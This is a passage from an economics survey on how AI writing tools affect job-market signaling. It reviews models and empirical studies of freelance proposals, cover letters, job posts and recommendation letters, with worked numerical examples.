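The discussion so far has left out the price of AI and treated whom it helps most as fixed. Cowgill and colleagues point out that AI companies partly control whom it helps, since they can design products that help experts show their skill or help novices get past screeners. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models companies that choose both their technology and their prices. In the model, applicants have high or low ability, and employers see an applicant's letter but not whether AI helped write it. AI saves low-ability applicants more effort per unit of quality than it saves high-ability ones. A company can charge a membership fee, a price per unit of use, or both.

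The cover-letter example from the start of this section shows Vaccari's results most clearly. Suppose half of applicants are able, there is no limit on how good a letter can be, and the values 0.2 and 0.3 measure only the effort of prompting and checking the AI, since computing costs almost nothing.

If there is only one AI company, its most profitable price is about 0.8 per unit. An able applicant can write a unit unaided for 1, so they will accept at most this price plus the 0.2 of effort that using the AI takes. A less able applicant trying to imitate them would need 0.3 of effort, for a total of 1.1 per unit, so a letter of quality 9.1 is enough to separate the two groups. If several companies offer the same AI, competition pushes the price down to the cost of computing, and the quality needed to separate them rises to 33.

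| | Before AI | One AI company | Several AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter quality that proves ability | 5 | 9.1 | 33.3 |
| Able applicant's effort | 5 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Able applicant's payment for AI | 0 | 7.3 | about 0 |
| What the able applicant keeps of the 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

Employers can tell exactly who is able in all three cases, yet able applicants do best without AI. Vaccari's measure of overall welfare counts the resources used up by effort, computing and development, but leaves out payments to the AI company because they only transfer money. By that measure, and ignoring development costs, the single company is better than no AI because it reduces wasted effort from 5 to 1.8 per able applicant. Competition is worse than no AI because it raises the waste to 6.7. Vaccari proves more generally that if a single company's best offer still separates the groups, competition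 between companies with the same technology uses more resources. Lower prices make imitation cheaper, so able applicants have to write even better letters.

This accounting assumes that a better letter has no value except as proof of ability. Part of the effort isn't wasted if applicants learn about the firm while writing, or if employers can read good letters faster.

The company can also profit by improving its tool for applicants who never use it. In the separating outcomes above, less able applicants don't use AI because they don't try to imitate able ones. If an improved tool let them write a unit for 0.25 instead of 0.3, they still wouldn't use it, but able applicants facing competitive prices would need a letter of quality 40 to prove their ability and would spend 8 on it. In Vaccari's example, one of two companies improves its tool for both groups. The letter quality needed to prove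 ability rises by 17%, and that company makes a profit. Welfare is lower than with the old tools, although employers identify ability perfectly in both cases. Applicants would waste even more without any AI, so the improvement undoes only part of AI's benefit.

The way a company charges for AI can also hide ability. Suppose it charges a membership fee of 3.4 and nothing for use. AI saves less able applicants 1.7 per unit of quality, so they subscribe once they want a letter of quality 2. Able applicants save only 0.8 per unit, so they write by hand until quality 4.25. Between qualities 2 and 4.25, improving a letter by one unit costs a less able applicant 0.3 and an able one 1, the reverse of Spence's condition.

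A slightly better letter is therefore not evidence of ability. At quality 2, a letter costs an able applicant 2 and a less able one 4, so the able applicant's cost advantage is 2. Once both groups use AI, the advantage is only 0.1 per unit of quality, so it reaches 2 again only at quality 20. An able applicant who wants to stand out needs a letter at least that good, which costs 7.4 instead of 2. Since half of applicants are able, sending the same quality-2 letter as everyone else is worth 5 to an able applicant. Standing out would gain them only another 5 for an extra 5.4, so they send the shared letter. Letters that separate the groups are also possible at this fee, but both groups are better off with the shared one, and Vaccari assumes that applicants settle on the outcome they all prefer.

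A company with almost no computing costs would earn more from the 0.8 price than from this membership. But if computing cost 0.8 per unit, that cost would use up everything AI saves an able applicant, so only less able applicants would be profitable customers. The company would then want the two groups to send the same letters. Competition might not solve this, because a rival that had to develop its own AI would expect prices to fall to the cost of computing as soon as it entered, so it could not recover its investment.

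### What the reader wants to know

All of these models assume that the employer wants one particular thing and that skill at producing letters gets in the way. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe this problem in general terms. People differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", which is how cheaply they can improve on it. As the stakes rise or gaming becomes easier, what people do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. A second paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), uses a simple version:

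observed action = natural action + m × β × gaming ability

Here m is how easy the action is to manipulate and β is how strongly the reader's decision depends on it. AI writing tools plausibly raise m for all kinds of letters.

The formula implies that letters become less informative as an employer gives them more weight. Suppose that before the employer rewards good letters, each extra point of quality goes with one extra point of ability. Once applicants start gaming, the employer might have to reduce the weight on letters until it settles at, say, 0.7, where each extra point of quality goes with 0.7 extra points of ability. The paper proves that the employer would do better to commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6. Applicants would game less, and the letters would become informative enough to justify a weight of about 0.75. The employer has to keep the weight at 0.6 anyway, because raising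 it would bring back the gaming. A firm that competes with others for staff may not be able to do this. In Spence's model the employer would have no reason to hold the weight down, because people differ in only one way and letters can reveal it completely.

The ability to game a signal may itself be worth knowing about. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between high- and low-income students was wider on the entrance exam, which is consistent with richer students preparing for it. Yet the entrance exam scores better predicted how students later did at college. The result shows that gaming doesn't always make a signal worse, though preparing for a test is not the same as having a chatbot write for you.

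Pitches written with AI may also reveal skill with AI. Cowgill and colleagues assume that employers want true experts and not effective users of AI, though they acknowledge that jobs may change. An employer might instead want to know how well someone will work with AI, which is the person's expertise plus the boost they get from AI. In their example where expertise and boost have a covariance of zero, pitches written with AI account for 75% of the variation in this sum, but only 25% of the variation in expertise alone.

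The effect of AI also depends on whether employers want people who write well. In the model, AI boosts are unrelated to luck, but for an employer hiring a bookkeeper, luck includes writing skill, which good bookkeepers may lack. Suppose writing skill makes up four-fifths of the luck in the example and is unrelated to bookkeeping ability. If AI lets everyone write equally well and changes nothing else, the average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.17, because employers no longer confuse good prose with good bookkeeping. An employer hiring a copywriter, however, would lose information about the skill the job requires.

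### Readers who do not expect AI

Cowgill and colleagues' main results assume that receivers know AI is available and adjust for it. They acknowledge that this may not describe recent years well, since some receivers may not realise that senders are using it. In the example, suppose AI raises the average pitch by 1 and receivers keep reading pitches as they did before. With a covariance of zero, their average loss is 1.25, compared with 0.75 for receivers who adjust and 1 for receivers who ignore pitches altogether. Even at a covariance of 1, where AI makes pitches more informative, receivers who don't adjust have a loss of 0.75, more than the 0.50 they had without AI.

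Most employers presumably now know that applicants use AI, but they often can't tell which ones, and this uncertainty causes errors. Suppose AI adds exactly 2 to anyone's pitch, and half of applicants use it, regardless of their expertise. The loss rises from 0.50 to about 0.66, because a good pitch could come from an expert or from a less expert applicant who used AI. If everyone used AI, the loss would return to 0.50, because employers could subtract 2 from every pitch.

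### Ability that people can still build

Vaccari treats ability as fixed, and contrasts this with Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, in which people develop skills. In their model, too, cheaper AI can raise the performance people need to prove their ability. Fixed ability is a reasonable assumption for one round of job applications but less so for a whole career, because people decide how much to learn based partly on what it will earn them.

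In the cover-letter example, an able applicant is 5 better off than a less able one before AI. The difference falls to 3.3 with several AI companies, 2 with the membership fee of 3.4, and 0.9 with one company charging by use. A bookkeeping course that costs 3 in fees and effort is therefore worth taking before AI and barely worth taking with several AI companies. It is not worth taking in the other two cases, even though employers can still tell perfectly who is able when a single AI company charges by use.

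These figures probably overstate the loss, because they include only what applicants gain from seeming able when they apply. Employers learn more about people's ability after hiring them. Cowgill and colleagues note that their model leaves this out, and that the threat of later punishment might discourage people from faking expertise. A bluffer who expects to lose the job within a month gains much less than 10 from a perfect letter, and a bookkeeper who really took the course needs such a letter less.

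## Proposals on freelance platforms before and after AI

Freelance platforms are a good place to test these models because they record what each applicant wrote, whom the employer hired and how the employer rated the work. Two research teams have used this kind of data from Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for remote work such as web development and graphic design.

An employer on Freelancer.com posts a short job description with a budget range. Freelancers apply with a written proposal and a bid, which is their price for the whole job. The platform ranks the applications mostly by the freelancers' reputation and past performance, and does not use the bid or the proposal. The employer reads as far down the list as they like, sends private messages to some applicants, and hires one of them or nobody. After the job, each side rates the other.

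### What a tailored proposal was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 freelancers.

To measure tailoring, they had an AI model answer nine questions about each proposal, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions ask whether the freelancer has read the post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood how complex the task is and shown initiative. The other four concern qualities that a copied proposal can also have, namely relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions count double:

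score = 18/28 × (2 × points for tailoring + points for general quality)

The score runs from 0 to 18. A proposal that nearly duplicates another by the same freelancer gets no points for tailoring. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, the AI's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the median time was 42 seconds. The median proposal had 79 words, more than most people can type in that time, so many freelancers must have pasted in text they already had. A proposal that discussed the specific job would have stood out.

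Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (about three points) improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. When the researchers separated the questions about tailoring from those about general quality, employers responded detectably only to tailoring. This fits Spence's account of signaling, because a freelancer can send one polished proposal to fifty employers but has to tailor each proposal separately. Even two minutes of effort per proposal can separate freelancers, because the average job attracted 29 applications, so most proposals failed and freelancers had to make the effort again each time.

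The scores also predicted how well the job went. Among 8,185 freelancers who got the job, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of completing it with a five-star rating. Much of this link seems to reflect effort. The same freelancer tended to score higher on applications they spent longer on, and the link between score and rating weakened by about 41% once the researchers accounted for that time.

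### What changed after ChatGPT

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave many of its paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers can't see who has used it. Galdin and Silbert compared proposals from before ChatGPT with those from late March 2024 onwards.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
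| Cut in bid worth as much as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in chance of five-star completion per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | About zero |

Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9 points. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with scores that high were much more likely than others to get the job. By 2024, the chance of getting the job, unadjusted for bids or reputation, was about the same at every score.

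The proposals' scores varied more than before, so they had not all become alike. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, information can be lost even when scores vary more.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence that proposals lost information, because it compares proposals with the quality of the work instead of with employers' reactions. The later period includes only 1,659 hired freelancers, but the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Adjusted for reputation, price and other visible characteristics, the estimate for the later period is 0.25 percentage points per point of score, with a margin of error that reaches about 0.8, compared with 1.6 before ChatGPT. The drop is smaller when measured per standard deviation, because scores now vary more.

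The time a freelancer spent on a proposal still predicted five-star completion almost as well as it had before AI. But employers couldn't see that time, and they could no longer judge it well from the proposal. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

### A simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing at all. In their model, each freelancer has an ability and a lowest acceptable price, and chooses a bid and an amount of effort, e. The effort costs them:

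cost of effort = e² ÷ (2 × exp(ability))

The same effort is therefore easier for a more able freelancer, as Spence's condition requires. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour before ChatGPT. They estimated how much extra effort improved a freelancer's chances, then worked out what ability would make the observed effort worthwhile. If two freelancers face the same odds and the same profit but one spends twice as long on the proposal, the model assigns that one a higher ability.

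By this measure, employers would pay $52 more for a freelancer whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The correlation between score and ability was 0.55, so scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in ability. Visible characteristics, such as reputation and country, accounted for only about 3%. "Ability" here covers only what freelancers reveal through effort. The model estimates the value of reputation separately, and employers would pay about $87 more for a freelancer with a high reputation than for one with no history on the platform.

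In the simulation, writing takes no effort and employers learn nothing from proposals. They hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because more able freelancers tend to need higher prices and so do worse when employers choose mainly on price. The average winning bid falls from $108 to $103. The combined gains of freelancers and employers from the market fall by 1%. Freelancers' gains fall by 4%, while employers' gains rise by less than 1% because lower prices more than make up for weaker hires.

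These figures come from simulating a complete loss of signals, which nobody has observed. In 2024, a higher score still helped a freelancer. The simulation keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT, so AI doesn't improve anyone's coding and employers don't introduce new tests. Its results also depend on treating effort as a sign of ability, but some freelancers may spend longer on a proposal because they particularly want the job or have little other work.

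### The AI Bid Writer

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the platform's tool, the AI Bid Writer. Their data cover about 5.5 million proposals for 106,714 jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites, between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by counting the keywords that a proposal shares with the job post, giving rarer words like "Shopify" more weight than common ones like "website".

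The tool was available only to members on certain paid plans, who submitted 85% of all bids. About 62% of them tried it, and it produced 17% of all proposals after the launch. Cui and colleagues compared how outcomes changed for freelancers with and without access. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a summer slowdown.

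OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model for ChatGPT, five weeks before the tool, and freelancers on the better plans may have been quicker to use that as well. The researchers allowed GPT-4 to affect the two groups differently, but assumed that the difference had settled within a month. This adjustment roughly halves the tool's estimated effect on callbacks, which are private conversations that an employer starts with an applicant.

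With the adjustment, using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations and the chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. Cui and colleagues describe the callback result as significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level. Their printed standard error suggests it narrowly passes the 5% test, but the estimate is imprecise either way, with a plausible range from almost nothing to nearly 7 points. The effect of access on callbacks also faded after two months, and the results for job offers were too imprecise to be useful. Because freelancers compete for the same jobs, some of the measured gain may be callbacks that people without the tool lost.

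Meanwhile, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and offers weakened by 79%. These figures are for a fixed increase in keyword overlap. Overlap seems to have varied more after the launch, so the declines per standard deviation would be smaller.

The tool gave the biggest boost to people whose earlier proposals had been the most generic. According to the study's estimates, access improved tailoring half as much for someone one standard deviation above the average in earlier tailoring as for someone one standard deviation below it. The true gap may be smaller, because the main analysis doesn't separate the tool's effect from regression to the mean. Someone whose few proposals before the launch happened to be unusually well tailored would probably have moved closer to the average anyway. Still, in Cowgill and colleagues' model,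 this pattern would be a negative covariance between the boost from AI and earlier skill at tailoring, though the boost may relate differently to skill at the job itself.

Most users barely edited the draft, submitting more than three-quarters of the AI-written proposals within a minute of clicking the button. When the same freelancer spent 3.5 minutes longer on a proposal, their chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher; the average chance was 0.6%. Editing may not be the cause, because freelancers probably spend more time on proposals for jobs that suit them.

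### Do weaker links mean lost information?

In both studies, tailoring came to count for less, though one measured it with an AI's judgement of each proposal and the other by counting keywords. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs that lead to a hire also hardly moves, from 40.9% to 40.2%, but employers hire noticeably less able people. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because counting hires doesn't show how able the hired workers are.

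The tool can help individual freelancers and still make proposals less useful as signals. An employer who can't tell which proposals came from the tool has to give a little less weight to all the well-tailored ones. A freelancer who switches from a generic proposal to an AI-written one can still gain, while someone who tailors every proposal by hand gets less credit for it.

The link between tailoring and hiring shows how employers respond to proposals, and it can weaken even if the proposals are as informative as ever. If every employer stopped reading them, for example, the link would disappear. This may have happened to some extent, because the average job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29, and employers looked at a smaller share of them. The researchers tried to allow for this by using clicks and rankings to estimate which applications each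 employer had considered.

The measures of tailoring may also miss information that proposals still contain. A proposal can score well on keywords by repeating the employer's own words. Suppose a freelancer deletes two such sentences from an AI draft and adds that they fixed the same checkout bug for a florist last year. The keyword score might fall, but the employer learns more. This could help explain why more time spent editing AI drafts was associated with lower tailoring scores in one study and more offers in the other.

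Employers may also care less than they used to about the differences between freelancers. If AI helps weaker programmers produce acceptable code, employers have less reason to search proposals for signs of ability, even when the proposals are informative. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this change in 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 on Upwork, a rival platform. They trained statistical models to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, then estimated how much each part of the freelancer's profile contributed to the prediction.

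Freelancers' self-descriptions, qualifications and client feedback all became less important to employers in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, such as translation, compared with unexposed work. The estimated declines were 2.8% for self-descriptions, 2.4% for education, employment and portfolios, and 2.9% for reputation. Price became 1.1% more important. These results suggest that the ease of writing text with AI was not the only problem, since that alone should have led employers to rely less on self-descriptions but at least as much on qualifications and client feedback.

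These percentages are hard to interpret, because a translator's profile, degree and past jobs all identify the person as a translator. When demand for translators falls, the models probably attribute some of the fall to those items, even if employers choose between translators exactly as before. Another of Siddiq and Zhang's tests is more convincing. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones. This advantage later shrank by about 6% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by about 10% more in the final year of data. The study has no data on proposals, so it can't show how much of the change on Freelancer.com has this cause, but the result makes it harder to attribute all of that change to uninformative writing.

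However, falling demand for ability can't easily explain why scores stopped predicting five-star completion. If AI had made everyone's work equally good, time spent on the application should also have stopped predicting five-star completion, but it didn't. The simplest explanation is that proposals used to show how much attention a freelancer had given the job, and many no longer do. Ratings exist only for freelancers who were hired, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. An employer who hired someone despite a poor proposal may have had another good reason to choose them, which would make proposals look less informative than they were.

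### When writing help did no visible harm

An earlier experiment suggests that help with writing doesn't necessarily hide ability. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who began signing up to a large freelance platform in June and July 2021. A randomly chosen half had a tool that flagged mistakes in spelling, grammar and word choice as they wrote the profile that serves as their résumé. The tool suggested corrections but didn't write the profile. The final version of the paper came out in 2025 under the names Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, because Emma van Inwegen now publishes as Emma Wiles.

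The platform approved the completed profiles of 194,700 people. Within a month, employers hired about 3.3% of those with the tool and 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8%. People with the tool didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the difference probably came from how employers reacted to their profiles.

Van Inwegen and colleagues considered two views of how good writing affects hiring. In what they call the signaling view, good writing is evidence of ability, so a tool that corrects everyone's mistakes should lead employers to hire less able workers and regret it. In the clarity view, good writing makes the facts easier to understand. For example, a skilled illustrator may write confusing English, and correcting it helps an employer see that the person can draw.

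In the paper's model of how clarity could work, writing a good résumé reveals how productive someone is, but the cost of writing one doesn't depend on productivity, as it does in Spence's model. A tool that lowers this cost lets more people show what they can do, so employers hire more of them and are just as satisfied afterwards.

Employers' private ratings fit this account. On a ten-point scale, they averaged 8.84 for people with the tool and 8.835 for those without. The researchers calculate that they would probably have noticed if the additional hires had been even 0.2 standard deviations worse. That seems optimistic, because only about 7% of the hires in the group with the tool were additional. If they had been a full point worse, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.07, which is within the margin of error of 0.1. The experiment is good evidence against widespread disappointment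 among employers, but it can't rule out that the additional hires were somewhat worse.

The two tools' different inputs help reconcile these results with those from Freelancer.com. The writing aid corrected what the jobseeker had typed, while the Freelancer.com tool drafts a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. The employer wrote the post and can read the profile, so by the data processing inequality an unedited draft contains no information about the freelancer that the employer couldn't already get, though it can save them from opening the profile. Before AI, a tailored proposal at least showed that someone had read the post and thought about it.

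### The same problem in job posts

Freelancers also have to judge employers, who know best what the job involves and how serious they are about hiring. Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI is likely to help more when writers want to inform readers than when they want to persuade them, and that job descriptions are one case where it might improve matches. An earlier experiment on another platform had a less encouraging result.

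Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, study an experiment in which a platform offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. According to an earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), the experiment involved 181,962 employers who were starting their first post in June and July 2023. Those with access to the AI could describe the job in a sentence or two, then receive a full draft and edit it.

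Offering employers AI help with writing job posts made them 19% more likely to post a job and cut the time they spent writing by 44%. It didn't lead to more hires because, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, the posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which almost exactly offset the increase in their number.

One reason is that employers gave the AI little information. Wiles and Horton give the example of an employer who asked for an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business media. The AI's draft repeated this request in longer sentences and added requirements such as attention to detail and time management. It didn't specify which publications to search or how far back to go, because the employer hadn't provided those details. Freelancers with the wrong experience are more likely to apply to a post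 that lacks such details.

The AI drafts also hid how much employers wanted to hire. Without AI, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote a longer one, so freelancers could reasonably treat length as a sign that the employer was serious. Wiles told MIT Sloan that AI removed this link between time and length. AI-drafted posts were all about the same length, and those that took employers the least time attracted more applicants. Some of these employers had no real interest in hiring and only wanted to see who was available.

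An employer who does want to hire has little to gain from leaving details out, unlike a seller whose bicycle has worn gears. Yet most employers who used the AI posted its draft unedited, like the users in Castro and colleagues' model who accept the default. As a result, freelancers wasted time applying for jobs that were vague or never likely to lead to a hire. Wiles and Horton estimate that these losses per post were six times the value of the time employers saved.

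## Cover letters and pitches in controlled experiments

Records from freelance platforms have two gaps. Employers rate only the people they hire, so researchers can't tell how good the rejected applicants were. Freelancers also decide for themselves whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In an experiment, researchers can fill the first gap by recruiting writers whose experience they already know, and the second by choosing at random who may use AI.

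### Guessing who is an expert

Cowgill and colleagues, whose model of pitches and expertise appears above, took the first route. In spring and summer 2023 they recruited 343 senders through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each sender had experience in one of two fields and none in the other. The jobseekers had worked in either data science or management consulting, and applied for a job in each. The entrepreneurs knew either retail or education, and pitched a business idea in each. For each field, senders wrote a pitch unaided and then could rewrite it with ChatGPT, so everyone produced four pitches, two of them in a field they didn't know.

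The 801 evaluators had experience of hiring or investing and made 6,440 evaluations, usually eight each. The researchers told them which pitches ChatGPT had helped with. The evaluators rated each pitch from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that the sender had experience in the field, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. They also said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a further check, such as a background investigation of a jobseeker.

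| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the pitch | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Average chance given that the sender is an expert | 45% | 45% |
| Evaluator confident and right | 22% | 19% |
| Evaluator confident and wrong | 17% | 16% |
| Average squared error | 0.304 | 0.308 |
| Payment offered for a further check | $37.27 | $39.37 |

ChatGPT raised the pitches' reading level from that of a school leaver to that of a final-year college student, but evaluators allowed for this and didn't start treating every writer as an expert. The pitches also became more alike, with the variance of their reading level falling by more than half. Evaluators made confident judgments (choosing the top or bottom range) less often, and a smaller share of those judgments were correct.

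Cowgill and colleagues summarise this as a 4–9% rise in screening errors. The 4% is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty, p × (1 − p), where p is the chance they gave that someone was an expert. The 9% is a rise in the squared gap between p and the truth, but it appears only when the researchers take the logarithm of that gap. The plain squared error barely changed, as the table shows. Taking logarithms gives more weight to changes in small errors. On the log scale, cutting the estimate for a real expert from 90% to 70% counts over four times as much as cutting it from 30% to 10%, whereas in plain squared error it counts only a quarter as much. The experiment is good evidence that evaluators made fewer very accurate estimates, but weak evidence that their estimates were further from the truth on average.

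Evaluators had little accuracy to lose. Averaged over all the pitches, they gave real experts a 47% chance of being experts and everyone else 43%. Always answering 50% would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. The evaluators were overconfident, so becoming more cautious should have made them more accurate. They were more cautious about ChatGPT pitches but did no better, which hints that those pitches were less informative.

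But some of the caution may have come from evaluators trusting a pitch less once they heard it involved ChatGPT, whatever it contained. This could also explain why they offered 6–9% more for further checks. (The offers were hypothetical, so they risked no money by distrusting a pitch.) The ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of the changes might have come from revising. A University of Michigan trial, *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, is designed to separate the use of AI from recruiters' belief that an applicant used it, but its registry entry lists it as still in development.

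### Experts writing in a second language

The average combines two opposite results. ChatGPT raised the logarithmic measure of error by nearly a fifth for senders from English-speaking countries but lowered it by about a sixth for those from other countries.

Cowgill and colleagues expected something like this. An entrepreneur from Poland who has spent years in education may know the English names of the relevant software even if their general English is weak. They can tell ChatGPT what to write about and notice its mistakes, which a novice with the same English cannot do. This fits the researchers' finding that among senders from non-English-speaking countries, experts' pitches changed more than novices' once ChatGPT was available. A novice who is fluent in English can keep asking ChatGPT questions until the pitch sounds like an expert's.

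This is the clearest experimental case of AI making text more informative about its sender, but only one measure shows it. Evaluators' uncertainty did not fall for either group. ChatGPT also raised ratings less for senders from non-English-speaking countries than for other senders. The model predicts the opposite for a group whose experts gain most.

### Better letters but no more interviews

Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues randomly assigned access to ChatGPT in *Labor Market Signals*, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026. In spring 2024 they recruited 137 students who were finishing degrees at two Dutch universities and looking for work. Each student had about an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. One group had a ten-minute lesson in prompting and could use ChatGPT with the free GPT-3.5 model. The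 researchers blocked ChatGPT for the other group, 18% of whom tried to open it anyway. Two recruiters from the firm then graded each application. They believed the exercise was testing whether the firm's recruiters agreed with one another.

| Part of the letter | Gain from ChatGPT, in standard deviations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole letter | 0.22 | ±0.23 |
| Introduction | 0.25 | ±0.23 |
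| Closing | 0.28 | ±0.22 |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | ±0.28 |
| Motivation | 0.15 | ±0.23 |
| Experience | 0.08 | ±0.22 |

The letters improved, although the gain for the whole letter narrowly misses the usual 5% significance test. Recruiters were not detectably keener to interview the people who had written them. Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by what recruiters care about. In their data, the grades for motivation and clarity best predicted an interview, and ChatGPT did not reliably improve either. It cut language errors by 39% but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Students did ask ChatGPT to write or improve the motivation section in 73% of the conversations the researchers recovered.

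The explanation is plausible, but these results don't establish it. The gain for motivation is only 0.10 below the gain for the introduction, well inside the margin of error. The interview result is also imprecise, and is compatible with ChatGPT either more than doubling the odds that a recruiter gives a higher interview rating or cutting those odds by a quarter.

ChatGPT helped most at the bottom of the grade distribution. At the 10th percentile, letters written with it were 0.32 standard deviations better than those written without it, and the gain shrank further up the scale. This looks like masking, since it narrows the gap between good and bad letters. But the weaker applicants here are just the people who wrote weaker letters. The researchers had no record of how well the students could do the job, so the experiment can't show how much harder it became for recruiters to tell good employees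 from bad ones. Cowgill and colleagues could measure that loss directly, though only for a crude split between people with and without experience.

These results differ from those of the résumé experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues, in which a tool that corrected jobseekers' own writing led to more hires. Abbas Nejad and colleagues note that only a fifth of those jobseekers came from English-speaking countries, while the students in their own study had all taken degrees taught in English. There was also less to correct in the students' letters, where 2.8% of the words contained a mistake, compared with about 8% in the earlier résumés.

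### What recruiters do when they know

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five letters from a set of twelve, half of which the students had written with ChatGPT. One group was told nothing about AI. Another was told that some of the letters involved ChatGPT and had to guess which. Their guesses were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The third group was told which letters ChatGPT had helped with.

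Recruiters who knew exactly which letters were AI-assisted did not mark them down. They rated strong letters that students had written alone 0.25 standard deviations higher than recruiters who had to guess did, and they were more willing to interview the writers. Abbas Nejad and colleagues read this as a reward for good unaided work.

Suspicion explains the results at least as well. Recruiters who knew exactly which letters were written with AI rated the strong unaided letters only 0.09 higher than recruiters who had heard nothing, which could easily be chance. Recruiters who had to guess rated the same letters 0.16 lower than those who had heard nothing. That drop accounts for most of the gap between knowing and guessing, although it could be chance too. If suspicion is the cause, good writers lose credit as soon as recruiters start wondering about AI, and regain it only when someone can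 vouch for the letter. Most employers now have to guess. The evidence is thin, however, because the set contained only two strong unaided letters.

Software may be better than recruiters at spotting AI. In *Can Residency Programs Detect Artificial Intelligence Use in Personal Statements?*, Cumbo, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 25 writing samples through three commercial detectors, which flagged the AI-written ones at high rates. An employer who knows that an applicant used AI still has to work out how good the applicant is.

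### What the confusion might cost

Abbas Nejad and colleagues used their results to estimate the loss to a whole labour market. In their model, the best firms hire the applicants who seem best on paper, and a good worker adds more value at a good firm. AI improves weak letters more than strong ones, and they estimate from the student experiment that it shrinks a one-point gap between two unaided letters to 0.61 points.

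If AI can't improve a perfect letter, which scores 10, it turns a letter worth 4 into one worth about 6.3. An employer who receives a 6.3 doesn't know whether AI improved it from a 4, so the employer assumes a value in between and underrates an applicant who wrote a 6.3 without AI. As a result, some good workers end up at worse firms. The estimated loss is about 0.4% of the value of all matches when half of applicants use AI, and peaks at about 0.8% when four-fifths do.

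If everyone uses AI, the loss disappears, because employers know that every letter scoring 6.3 started as a 4. This holds only if AI keeps the letters in their original order. If some people get more out of a chatbot than others for reasons unrelated to ability, as in Cowgill and colleagues' model, employers can't infer the original scores, and the loss remains.

### Personal sections since 2024

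Both experiments used models that are now long out of date, so their results are best treated as historical. The finding that ChatGPT was little help with motivation is the most likely to have changed, because GPT-3.5 could not search the web. A student who wanted to mention something specific about Philips had to supply it.

Judd Kessler, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that the best letters he has received in 15 years of hiring research assistants all arrived in the past twelve months. They all mention his research papers. He used to take that as a sign that the applicant really wanted to work with him, but now assumes that an AI model summarised the papers and worked them into the letter. Instead, he looks at who takes his course or comes to his office hours.

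A dozen technology hiring managers, recruiters and lawyers gave LeadDev a less flattering account, saying that the letters they receive have become so alike that they are almost meaningless. Both accounts can be true, because a letter can include many details about the employer, and so read as personal, without distinguishing one applicant from the next.

*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* studies a related kind of letter. It compares traditional and AI-generated references for medical graduates applying for specialist training. Experienced faculty members scored the letters from 1 to 5.

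| | Traditional letters | AI-generated letters |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger students | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| Weaker students | 2.85 | 4.17 |
| Difference | 0.78 | −0.04 |

The AI letters were better for both groups, and a reader could no longer tell the groups apart by the letters' quality. This loss of information was larger than in either experiment with cover letters.

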